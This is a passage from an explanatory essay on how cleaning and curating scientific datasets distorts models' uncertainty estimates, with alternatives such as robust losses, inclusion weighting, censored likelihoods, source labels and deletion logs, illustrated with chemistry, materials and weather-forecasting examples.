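A small σ increases the penalty for errors, while a large σ adds to the loss whatever the error. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. The error bars therefore reflect the scatter left after cleaning, and they shrink if an outlier filter has removed some of it.

### Repeated measurements that agree too well

Suppose a database holds pairs of repeated measurements, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two measurements then has standard deviation √2 σ. A curator who distrusts contradictions keeps a pair only if its values differ by less than σ. This limit is 1/√2, or 0.7071, standard deviations of the difference, so the share of pairs that survives is

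2Φ(0.7071) − 1 = 0.5205.

To estimate the noise variance from pairs, researchers halve the average squared difference. The earlier formula for the variance after a cut gives the fraction that remains:

1 − 2 × 0.7071 × 0.3107 / 0.5205 = 0.156.

In the 52% of pairs that remain, the noise appears to be about 40% of its true size, since the square root of 0.156 is 0.39. An error bar based on that estimate and meant to contain 95% of measurements would contain 56%.

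If the noise is normal, the averages of the surviving pairs are typically no closer to the truth than those of the discarded pairs, because the average of two measurements is independent of the difference between them. The rule helps only if some disagreements come from gross mistakes, such as wrong units, and a limit of 4σ on the difference would catch most of those while keeping 99.5% of the good pairs.

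Real limits are usually looser than σ. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* describes a model that predicts how well compounds block thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme. Its training data combine two measures of potency: *K*ᵢ, which describes how tightly a compound binds, and IC₅₀, the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity in a particular test. When a compound had both, the researchers kept it only if the two median values were within 1 log unit (a factor of ten) of each other, which excluded 49 compounds.

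*Lo-Hi* (2023), a drug-discovery benchmark, cites typical noise of 0.56 log units for *K*ᵢ values and 0.68 for IC₅₀ values in the ChEMBL database. Applied to single measurements with that much noise, the thrombin rule would remove about 26% of the pairs, and the noise estimated from the rest would be 60% of its true size. The researchers did have a good reason for the rule, since *K*ᵢ and IC₅₀ are different quantities.

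### Databases that keep one value per material

Cleaning can remove evidence of uncertainty, as it has in datasets of measured band gaps. A band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) describes a dataset whose builders excluded entries that reported a range, such as 3.0–3.2 eV, so that every material would have a single number, and replaced repeated measurements with their median. For *Compositional Representation of Polymorphic Crystalline Materials* (2023), researchers reduced 3,895 measured band gaps to 2,482 by averaging. According to *Quantifying the performance of machine learning models in materials discovery* (2022), the builders of Matbench, a widely used set of benchmarks, kept the reported value closest to the mean for each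 composition.

Averaging is much more defensible than discarding pairs that disagree, because it makes the labels more accurate. The average of four independent measurements has half the noise of a single measurement. But a model that learned its error bars from such averages would be overconfident about the next single measurement. Its 95% interval would contain that measurement only 67% of the time, even if the model had no other source of error. The dataset also needs to record how many measurements each average contains.

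A model can also look more accurate on a tidy dataset than it is on other data. *Accurate Prediction of Experimental Band Gaps from Large Language Model-Based Data Extraction* (2023) compares models trained on different collections. The model trained on Matbench had an average error of 0.41 eV on held-out parts of that collection, the lowest of any model in the comparison. On a common test set, its error was 0.76–0.78 eV, depending on whose labels were used. A user who took 0.41 eV as the expected error would have understated the error on the common test set by nearly half. The comparison doesn't show that merging duplicates caused this, because the Matbench band gaps also cover a narrower range than those in the other collections.

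### When the labels are as rough as the model

Noise in the labels used for testing also limits what a test can show. If the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, then

measured error² = model's true error² + label error².

In *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured the errors in the force labels of four molecular datasets used to train interatomic potentials. They took 1,000 structures from each dataset and recalculated the forces with the same functional but stricter numerical settings. The typical error was 1.7 meV/Å in SPICE, 4.8 in AIMNet2, 26.9 in Transition1x and 33.2 in ANI-1x. The best general-purpose potentials have errors of around 10 meV/Å.

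A potential with a true error of 10 meV/Å would have a measured error of 11.1 meV/Å against labels as good as AIMNet2's, but 34.7 against labels as rough as ANI-1x's. Halving its true error would lower the second figure only to 33.6. The label errors act like noise because they come partly from software settings that the model has no information about, even though rerunning the same calculation would give the same wrong force.

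The forces on an isolated molecule should add up to zero, so curators can filter out some bad calculations by checking the net force. This check misses errors that cancel, and Kuryla and colleagues found many structures with small net forces whose individual forces were still off by more than 1 meV/Å. In SPICE, the largest errors often occurred in molecules containing bromine or iodine. Removing those molecules would reduce the uncertainty from noise but increase the uncertainty from having less data on these two elements.

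The noise in solubility data comes from differences between laboratories. Measurements typically differ by 0.6–0.7 log units between laboratories, but often by 0.2 or less within one, according to figures cited in *DISSOLVR* (2026). In *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*, Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025) trained two different models on published solubilities in organic solvents. On one test set of new compounds, both had a root-mean-square error of 0.83 log units, while measurements of the same solution from different sources differed by 0.75. The models also stopped improving after training on data from about 500 experiments. Attia and colleagues conclude that the models are close to the aleatoric limit, the error that remains however good a model is.

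The limit may be lower than they suggest. The 0.75 figure comes from comparing two noisy values, so it includes the noise of both. If the sources are equally noisy and their errors independent, each has noise of 0.75/√2, or 0.53, and a perfect model would score 0.53. The models' own error would then be √(0.83² − 0.53²), or 0.64, so they could still improve a lot. The 0.75 also comes from only 34 solutions of eight compounds. The two models' predictions agreed with each other better than with the test data. This is consistent with a noise limit, but it could also happen if both models had learned the same bias from their shared training set.

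Other studies suggest that lack of data still matters. *Prediction of aqueous intrinsic solubility of druglike molecules using Random Forest regression* notes that early models did well on simple molecules, and that their training sets contained too few of the nearly insoluble, drug-like compounds that are hardest to measure. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) compares models with repeated laboratory tests at the drug company Amgen. The models were far less accurate than the repeated tests, so something other than measurement noise limited their accuracy.

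Noise in training labels matters less than noise in test labels, because a model can partly average it out. In *Effect of Data Quality and Data Quantity*, a solubility model trained on a larger, noisier dataset did about as well as one trained on a smaller, clean one.

Choosing data by how chemists made the measurements, rather than by whether the results agree, can reduce noise without disguising it. Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, compared ChEMBL results for the same compound and protein from different laboratory tests (assays). With light cleaning, 64% of the pairs of IC₅₀ values differed by more than 0.3 log units, about a factor of two, and 27% differed by more than a factor of ten. When they required nearly all the recorded assay details to match, those shares fell to 48% and 13%, but they had to discard almost 99% of the data.

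The noise also has heavy tails. If the differences followed a bell curve and 64% were above 0.3, only 12% would be above 1. A rule that deletes pairs for disagreeing would therefore hide a lot of real noise. But Landrum and Riniker made their noise estimate more accurate by deleting pairs with identical values, which are probably copies of one measurement from an earlier paper. If a fifth of the pairs were copies, leaving them in would understate the noise by 11%.

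### Error bars on unfamiliar structures

Interatomic potentials can seem well calibrated until someone uses them on a new kind of structure. Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, added three kinds of error estimator to two versions of the potential MACE. They trained the estimators on crystal relaxations from the Materials Project, with or without a larger set from Alexandria, and tested them on similar crystals and on seven datasets of molecules attaching to surfaces.

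The miscalibration score is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of cases in which the true value fell inside the interval. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible. On familiar crystals, the scores ranged from 0.005 to 0.105. On the surfaces, some estimators averaged more than 0.35. If all of that gap were overconfidence, the intervals would contain the true value less than 15% of the time, averaged over all confidence levels, when they should contain it 50% of the time.

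The estimators were better at ranking predictions by reliability. The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error reached 0.76 in the best case but was negative in others, meaning that worse predictions tended to get smaller error bars. For one kind of estimator, the correlation was negative on four of the seven datasets with the older potential and less data, but on only one with the newer potential and more data. Calibration showed no such clear trend. More varied data may therefore help a model identify doubtful structures without helping it estimate how large the errors will be.

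Another common way to estimate uncertainty is to compare the predictions of several models, but models trained on the same data can have the same gap. The AI ensembles for tropical cyclones had this problem. Their wind forecasts were too close to each other and fell below the actual winds.

Schmid and colleagues found miscalibration on unfamiliar structures, but they did not compare cleaned data with uncleaned data or trace the miscalibration to curation.

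### Confidence on climate and chemistry questions

Reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) hid these labels and asked language models to guess them. On 300 statements, GPT-4 was right 47% of the time when given four examples, compared with 36% for three people who weren't climate experts. The models tended to guess too high a confidence level for statements labelled low or medium.

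Guessing may explain part of this. Someone who is unsure and picks a middle label will rate the weakest statements too high and the strongest too low. GPT-4's ratings were only 0.08 of a category too high on average across all the statements.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time without web search and 89.3% with it. Giving a related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, more time to reason made it more overconfident. They conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. However, the IPCC publishes these statements with the labels attached, so the search may have found the answers.

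The IPCC's own selection could also influence what models learn. Its scale has a fifth level, very low confidence, but authors leave nearly all such statements out of the final reports for lack of evidence, so a model trained on the reports would rarely see that label. Neither study tested whether this affects the models' guesses. Matching the experts' labels is a different skill from knowing when one's own answer is wrong.

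ChemBench tests that second skill more directly. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, asked models to rate their confidence in their answers to chemistry questions from 1 to 5. Most of the models they checked were poorly calibrated. On one group of questions about chemical safety, GPT-4 rated its confidence 1 on the only question it answered correctly and an average of 4 on the six it got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better calibrated overall, but on questions about hazard symbols its average ratings were almost the same for correct answers (2.0) and incorrect ones (1.83).

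Models still misstated their uncertainty in tests from 2026, though the tests were not specific to science. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model would show this pattern if its confidence varied less than its accuracy across tasks.

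ffrench-Constant (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. The test uses the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Several models did worse than that despite reasonable accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the same as a model that is always certain and wrong 37% of the time. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

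All five studies measure finished models, so they can't separate the effects of curated text from those of later training that rewards confident answers.

### An experiment that varied the curation

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from image recognition. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) examines datasets that include only images whose labels people agree on. Suppose 80% of people would call a blurry picture a cat and 20% a dog, and curators keep a picture only if three people give it the same label. All three say cat with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and dog with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. So the picture has a 52% chance of being kept, and if it is, the chance that its label is "cat" is 0.512/0.520, or 98.5%.

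A model trained on many such pictures learns to assign 98.5% probability to a label that a fifth of people would dispute. It would look perfectly calibrated on a test set that curators chose in the same way. Training on pathology slides limited to unanimous diagnoses would have the same effect.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) tested how varying the strength of artificial curation affects Bayesian neural networks, which combine the predictions of many plausible models. Curation could produce an effect in which the networks predicted better when the researchers gave extra weight to the most likely models, as theory predicts if curated labels are less ambiguous than the networks assume. But the effect did not appear in a real curated dataset, and two other causes could each produce it without curation. The experiment shows that curation can change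 how confident a network should be, but not that curation explains the miscalibration of scientific models.

### Why recalibration fails on cleaned data

Developers can often correct a model's stated uncertainty without retraining the model. In the simplest recalibration, they compare the model's errors on held-out cases with its error bars. If the errors are typically twice as large as stated, they double every error bar.

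Conformal prediction goes further and guarantees how often an interval will contain the truth. A developer takes 99 held-out cases, sorts the model's errors by size and uses the 90th smallest as the half-width of every future interval. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case the interval contains the truth. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because larger errors produce wider intervals.

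The argument fails if a filter has removed cases with large errors from the held-out data. If the filter keeps a share *P* of all cases and removes those with the largest errors, then

actual coverage = stated coverage × *P*.

In the duplicate example, suppose a developer uses the surviving pairs to set an interval that should contain 90% of repeat measurements. The interval will contain only 47% of all repeats (0.9 × 52%). Rescaling the error bars doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would calculate the scaling factor from the same surviving pairs. Testing on more surviving pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would show 90% coverage.

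Average coverage can also look acceptable when intervals fail on rare cases. If storms are 1% of cases and a filter removes them all, the intervals might miss every storm, yet overall coverage can't fall below 89%. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) uses a related method that learns a different interval width for each kind of atomic environment. This should help with environments well represented in the data, but the method can't learn a suitable width for those a filter has removed.

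Recalibration works when the held-out data resemble the cases that matter. When Schmid and colleagues fine-tuned their estimators on two of the surface datasets and recalibrated them, miscalibration fell below 0.1 in almost every case, even for molecules that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Developers can also limit outlier removal to the training data. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (2026) applied interquartile fences to the training materials but left the test sets unfiltered.

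Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, removed outliers before calibration. They wanted error bars that reflect how far a potential's predictions are from experiment, not just from DFT. They trained five potentials on different DFT methods, then used measurements of 222 molecules and 44 solids to turn the differences between the potentials' predictions into error bars. Before the final fit, they dropped some solids for technical reasons. Potassium, for example, needs a potential with a longer range. But they dropped carbon and vanadium because the potentials gave similar values for the stiffness of these solids, and those values were badly wrong. They dropped calcium because the same thing happened with a different property.

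Confident errors like these are the best evidence of overconfidence. Suppose the error bars fitted the other 36 solids well and the three dropped ones were each wrong by five times the stated uncertainty. Including the three in the fit would widen the error bars by 69% for every solid, making the model underconfident about the other 36. That is a reason to leave the three out of the fit, but anyone reporting the model's calibration should still count them. On the solids and molecules that remained, the stated uncertainties were about right for three of the four properties. For the fourth, the energy that holds a solid together, actual errors were about twice as large as stated where the stated uncertainty was small.

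Kellner and colleagues also ran a more independent test on liquids, which they had not used for calibration. Larger error bars on the density went with larger errors. But when they predicted how the atoms in each liquid are arranged, the error bars were too small for a few liquids, including vanadium. They attribute this to experimental faults that earlier papers had reported. That may be right, but the potentials could also be at fault, since vanadium was one of the solids they had dropped because its predictions had large errors and small error bars.

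## When does cleaning help, and what can replace deletion?

Deleting records that describe something impossible improves a model, but developers usually have better options for records that are merely unlikely.

### Faults that warp an energy surface

An interatomic potential's forces come from the slopes of its energy surface, so one wrong energy can spoil many forces. Suppose a DFT calculation converges to the wrong electronic state and gives an ordinary structure an energy 2 eV too high. If the dataset also holds a correct calculation for nearly the same structure, with one atom 0.01 Å away, the surface must rise 2 eV over 0.01 Å to fit both, which means a force of 200 eV/Å on an atom where the true force is almost zero. A model will usually fit energies between the two instead, which makes its predictions for similar structures wrong as well.

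ChemReporter, the curation tool that Bluntzer and colleagues released in 2026, looks for three general faults:

- impossible bonding, such as a carbon atom bonded to five or more others
- loose fragments, such as a single atom floating away from its molecule
- pairs of atoms much closer together than their sizes allow

For molecules on catalyst surfaces, it also flags a molecule pressed against several surface atoms, a surface that has split, and a molecule that has sunk below the top layer or drifted out of the simulation box. Real molecules sometimes leave surfaces, so the last rule narrows the dataset as well as cleaning it. None of the three general checks tests the energy, so a sound structure in the wrong electronic state would pass them.

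Bluntzer and colleagues accept removing data only if the data are unphysical or of poor quality, or if the developer wants a model for a narrow purpose and documents the limits. A structure that a model merely predicts poorly meets neither condition, and removing it would raise the model's score without improving the model. Following this standard means setting the rules for removal before looking at the model's errors.

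Their retraining test is good evidence that deletion can help with ordinary structures. A force limit of 15 eV/Å removed under 0.4% of the structures, and seven of the eight error measures improved. The largest gain was for the potential ViSNet, whose average energy error fell by 9%, from 26.9 to 24.4 thousandths of an electronvolt.

Replacing faulty values can also help. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes an experiment with ObsCast, a model that forecasts US weather. Its developers trained the same forecasting network on two sets of target maps, one from a standard US weather analysis and one that another network produced from observations. Training on the second set gave better forecasts of most near-surface variables. Some improvement was to be expected, because the test measured errors at weather stations and the second set agreed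 more closely with station measurements.

### Twelve recipes and a random half

Most standard recipes for selecting data do more than remove impossible records. Li and colleagues took 12 recipes from the literature for each of three biological fields. Some filter by quality, while others balance the categories, spread the selection across the data, or choose by difficulty. Each recipe had to keep exactly half of the data, and the researchers trained a fixed model on that half.

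The recipes did no better on average than a random half of the data, and they did 0.8–8.3% worse than the full data, depending on the task. Even the best recipe for each combination of dataset and model, picked after seeing the results, improved only modestly on the full data.

Selecting cells from several laboratory batches was the top-ranked recipe for one model but ranked eleventh for another. The first model takes the batch label as an input. The second isn't given the label, and its training penalises differences between its internal representations of the batches. Li and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in what the models already do. For example, if a classifier already gives rare cell types extra weight, a recipe that balances the types is redundant or harmful.

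Every recipe discarded half of the data, so most of what it removed was probably sound. The study therefore gives a strong reason to test a recipe on the model that will use the data, but it offers little evidence about filters like ChemReporter's, which remove a few clearly wrong records.

### An agent that gave up too soon

Testing recipes takes many training runs, so Li and colleagues gave the work to AI agents. An agent writes a rule for choosing half of the data, trains the model on that half, sees the score and tries again. In biology, it gets 15 attempts. Models trained on the halves that agents chose scored higher than models trained on the full dataset in all 24 reported comparisons.

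The researchers then gave the agents a memory for recording their conclusions, but the conclusions were often too broad. One agent was choosing cells to train a cell-type classifier. It added class balancing to a rule that already filtered cells by confidence, and the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent concluded that balancing doesn't help and never tried it with another filter. Another agent tried 1,684 genes and then 2,191, scored lower both times than with the default 2,000, and recorded that 2,000 was already best.

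The remedy is to make the agent predict each score before the training run and compare the prediction with the result. If it predicts that balancing will add 0.01 and the score instead falls by 0.007, it has to explain the gap. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the agent attributes the drop to combining balancing with the filter, so it can still try balancing elsewhere.

Agents with both memory and prediction outscored the basic agents in 29 of 30 biological comparisons. On two tasks where memory and prediction were also tested separately, memory added 0.4 and 1.7 points to the score, prediction changed it by −0.1 and +0.5, and the two together added 1.0 and 3.4. Prediction seems to help mainly when the agent can keep the corrected conclusion.

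The reported score is the best of the 15, and the agent saw each score before writing its next rule. Part of the gain over the full dataset may therefore be luck that would not carry over to new data. The comparison between the two kinds of agent is fairer, because both had 15 attempts. Each score came from a single training run, so a drop of 0.007 may be noise. The method suits small biological models that train quickly, but few groups could afford to train a large weather model 15 times to choose a filter.

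### Flags and robust losses

A developer who doubts a record can keep it and flag it, as the HadISD weather archive does. The developer can then measure the effect of deletion by training one model with the flagged records and one without. This requires a second training run, and someone still has to decide which model to use.

A robust loss keeps every record but limits its influence. The best known is the Huber loss, which ECMWF's gentler check on pressure readings also uses. For an error *r* and a limit δ that the developer chooses,

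loss = *r*²/2 if |*r*| ≤ δ, and δ|*r*| − δ²/2 if |*r*| > δ.

Up to the limit, the Huber loss is ordinary squared error. Beyond it, the loss grows linearly, so a record's influence on the model stops increasing. In the earlier example, a single entry of 9999 among 999 real pressure readings raised the average by 9 hPa. With a Huber loss and a limit of 20 hPa, the same entry raises the estimate by about 0.02 hPa.

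A robust loss can bias the average when data are skewed. In the earlier rainfall example, deletion at three standard deviations lowered the average by 7.5%. A Huber loss with the same limit lowers it by only 1.9%, but one with a limit of one standard deviation lowers it by 16%, which is worse than deletion. A robust loss also treats a real hurricane and a typing error alike if they are equally far from the prediction.

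### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

If some kinds of record were less likely to get into a dataset, a developer can give the ones that did more weight. When record *i* had a probability π*ᵢ* of being included, the corrected loss is

total loss = Σ (loss on record *i*) / π*ᵢ*.

In the earlier example, a quality check kept only 4 of the 10 storm readings in a set of 1,000. Each surviving storm reading had a 40% chance of inclusion, so it gets a weight of 2.5. Storms then make up 1% of the total weight again. But if the check removed the six deepest readings, the remaining four are too mild, and weighting can't correct that. Any error in one of the four also counts two and a half times.

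Weighting cannot restore a kind of record that had no chance of being kept, such as any value beyond a fixed limit. Curators who thin out data to save space can avoid this problem by keeping a random sample and recording the probability of keeping each record. If they keep a random tenth of the near-duplicates in a set of calculations, for example, a developer can give each one a weight of 10. The method is unsuitable for records that are mostly errors, because the weights would multiply the errors.

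The probability that a result enters the data is hardest to find for published research. If chemists reported 80% of successes with a popular ingredient and 10% with an unpopular one, weighting the reported successes by 1.25 and 10 would restore the balance, but nobody has measured those percentages.

### Telling the model where a number came from

A model that knows the source of each number can learn how the sources differ. In the earlier example of two energy databases, a model without labels placed oxides 16 meV too high relative to alloys. If the source is an input, the model can predict

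*f*(*x*) + *b*ₛ,

the true energy plus the source's offset. A user then asks for every prediction on the first database's scale, and the 16 meV error disappears.

This works because each database contains both alloys and oxides. If one held only alloys and the other only oxides, the source label would carry the same information as the chemistry, and the model couldn't separate the offset between databases from a real difference between the materials. The user also has to choose a source label for each prediction, and the model won't have learned a label for a new instrument.

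Details about the measurement can serve the same purpose as a label. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google weather model that learns partly from station readings. When the model predicts a temperature, its inputs include the station's exact elevation and whether the reading comes from land or from a ship or buoy, so a mountain station that reads colder than the surrounding grid square doesn't look like an error.

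### A yield recorded only as "below 5%"

Laboratory records often contain a limit instead of a value, such as a yield "below 5%". Statisticians call such a value censored. Deleting it makes the reaction look better than it is, and entering 0% or 5% invents a measurement. A censored likelihood keeps the record and uses only the information that the yield was below 5%.

Suppose a model predicts a yield of μ, and results scatter around the prediction in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, all in percentage points. The loss on an exact yield *y* is

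(*y* − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ,

and the loss on a yield recorded as "below 5%" is

−ln Φ((5 − μ)/σ),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The second formula is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a yield below 5%. With σ at 10, a prediction of 30% has a loss of 5.1 on such a record, a prediction of 5% has a loss of 0.69, and a prediction of 0% has a loss of 0.37. The record pushes the prediction down without specifying how far below 5% the yield was.

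Now suppose that chemists ran one reaction ten times. Four yields averaged 15%, and six were "below 5%".

| Treatment of the six low yields | Best value of μ | Predicted chance that the next yield is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 15 | 84% |
| Entered as 0% | 6 | 54% |
| Censored likelihood | 4 | 46% |

Forty percent of the attempts actually gave more than 5%. The last value of μ isn't the average yield, because the bell curve extends below zero and yields can't be negative. Counting values below zero as zero gives an average of 6.3%. That is plausible, since the true average must be between 6%, if all six attempts below the limit gave nothing, and 9%, if all six just missed it.

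The formula also works when laboratories use different limits. If one dataset records failures as "below 1%" and another as "below 5%", the developer puts each record's own limit in place of the 5, and can merge the data without a single agreed definition of failure.

The main objection is that a mistake, such as using a wet flask, can also give a yield below 5%. If mistakes ruin a share *e* of attempts, the probability inside the logarithm becomes *e* + (1 − *e*)Φ((5 − μ)/σ). With *e* at 10%, the loss for predicting a 30% yield falls from 5.1 to 2.2, so a single failure counts less heavily against a good reaction. The developer has to estimate *e* and assume a shape for the scatter. The method can't help if nobody recorded that the reaction was tried.

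### Weather models that skip the reanalysis

Weather forecasters are testing a more radical alternative: training models directly on observations, which avoids some strict filters. For example, *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports that ERA5's procedure for estimating air temperature near the ground rejects any reading that differs from a short forecast by more than 7.5°C. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERA5's main analysis also uses less than 5% of the available observations.

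*GraphDOP* (2024) describes an ECMWF model trained only on readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments. The model uses 12 hours of readings to predict those of the next 12 hours, without reanalysis maps. Its developers still clean the data. For some conventional instruments, they remove gross outliers by comparing readings with ERA5, which they acknowledge leaves the dataset partly dependent on the reanalysis. They also leave out winds derived from cloud movement, because estimating the height of those winds usually requires a weather model. The loss gives each type of observation a fixed weight to balance the types against one another, not to correct for missing readings.

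*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) compared a newer version of GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model, run at the same resolution, for June 2022 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. GraphDOP's near-ground temperature error started at 1.8°C, compared with 2.4°C for the physics-based model, and stayed lower until about day four. Its surface wind errors were lower for all ten days. Higher in the atmosphere, the two models were about equal for the first 24–36 hours, and then the physics-based model was better.

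GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter, which its developers attribute partly to a lack of snow observations. The comparison with surface readings favours GraphDOP somewhat, because it learned to predict those readings, while a physics-based model predicts conditions averaged over a grid square. By April 2026, an experimental version of GraphDOP was running daily. In slides from that month, Boucher and colleagues describe quality control as still important and list the loss of an instrument among the problems of running in real time.

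Aardvark also forecasts from raw observations, but its training relied on reanalysis. Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) write in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* that they first trained the model to reproduce ERA5, because many instruments have short records, and then fine-tuned it. Aardvark therefore learned from maps that had already been through ECMWF's checks. Using about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems, it predicted surface temperature and pressure for 2018 better than the main US global model at every lead time. It was worse than both the US and European models at predicting the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, at lead times of up to eight days. These scores used ERA5 as the truth, so they can't show whether Aardvark avoids ERA5's errors.

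A model can also build its own reanalysis from observations. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes a prototype covering 1981–2022 that did not use ERA5 as a target. Its upper-level winds were nearly as accurate as ERA5's when both were compared at the same resolution with readings that neither had used. But it makes some very dry parts of the atmosphere too humid. It also underestimates the strength of hurricanes, as expected with a grid of about 112 km, so removing the reanalysis from training doesn't remove every bias towards mild storms.

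The strongest recent results come from combining processed and raw data. WeatherNext 3 learns from both weather analyses and raw observations. Rasp and colleagues found that its temperature forecasts for airport stations not in its training data scored up to 30% better than its predecessor's and 40% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

During development, however, the model had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. Accuracy at the held-out stations did not fall. The held-out stations were a random 5% of networks concentrated in Europe and North America, so their scores alone would not have revealed the biases. The fix also reintroduces any errors the gridded data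 have in places with few stations.

*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) also warns that relying on observations alone would make forecasts vulnerable to interruptions, recalibrated instruments and upgrades to the observing network. When a satellite fails, a physics-based model still has its equations, but a model trained only on observations must have learned to forecast without that satellite's data.

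### Keeping a list of what was removed

If a dataset comes with a record of its deletions, later users can check them and reverse the ones they disagree with. A useful record lists each rule and its threshold, the identifier and original value of every deleted entry, and the number of deletions by category, place and date. The percentage of entries deleted isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't show how much the deletions reduced the spread of the data.

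ChemReporter makes much of the cleaning easy to reconstruct. It keeps a key linking each structure to its original entry and a settings file that stores the filters, the sampling method and the random seed. Someone with that file and the same version of the database can repeat the export and list what it left out. But the developers have to preserve both the file and the database version, which the tool can't ensure.

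*Beyond IID* (2026) is an example of a fuller public record. Its developers screened 1,128 tables for a benchmark and kept 142. They published the main reasons for exclusion, their notes on anomalies, and a notebook for each accepted dataset with the code that processed it. At least one of four curators reviewed each selected dataset, and two or more reviewed 51% of them. The developers describe the work as extremely labour-intensive and had limited success handing it to AI agents.

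Storage is a much smaller problem. A list of the 3.6 million values that NOAA's checks flag would take up 72 megabytes at 20 bytes per value. Some records, such as a company's failed reactions or patients' data, can't be made public, but a developer could still publish its cleaning rules and the number of records they flag.

### Why failures go unshared

A record of deletions can't include results that researchers never shared. Failed reactions can improve a model's predictions, and structures far from equilibrium and synthetic storms may improve other models, but someone has to supply them. Shared databases such as the Open Reaction Database and public archives of inactive drug compounds already exist, but they depend on voluntary contributions.

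The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers about null, or negative, results. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports the concerns of 1,489 who had such results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried to.

| Concern about publishing null results | Share of the 1,489 |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept them | 69% |
| Not knowing which journal to try | 52% |
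| Not knowing that it was possible | 37% |
| Fewer citations | 35% |
| No incentive | 32% |
| Too time-consuming | 20% |
| Doubt that sharing them is useful | 4% |

Researchers may fear rejection of null results more than they need to. Among 2,119 researchers who had submitted a paper based mostly on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their latest one, and 37% said it had been rejected. But researchers who submit null results probably have stronger papers than those who don't, and the 58% includes papers that were accepted only after several attempts. After a first rejection, one medical researcher in Denmark spent two years sending a paper to 11 more journals, and had to make it sound less negative before one accepted it.

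Some of the remedies are easy to try. Better information might help, because only 15% of all the researchers knew of a journal that encourages null results, and 55% knew of no support for sharing them. Those who knew of support from their institution or funder were more likely to have shared their null results or tried to, but the support may not be the reason, since people who want to share are also more likely to look for it.

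For a training set, each failure needs only a database entry, not a journal article. If each entry took five minutes, a chemist could record the 95 failed reactions behind a paper on five new compounds in about eight hours. That is far less work than writing a paper, but chemists currently get little credit for it. Funders could pay for that time and require the entries as a condition of a grant. Chemists might still leave out failures that could help a rival, so a shared database would also need to record how many experiments each laboratory ran in total.
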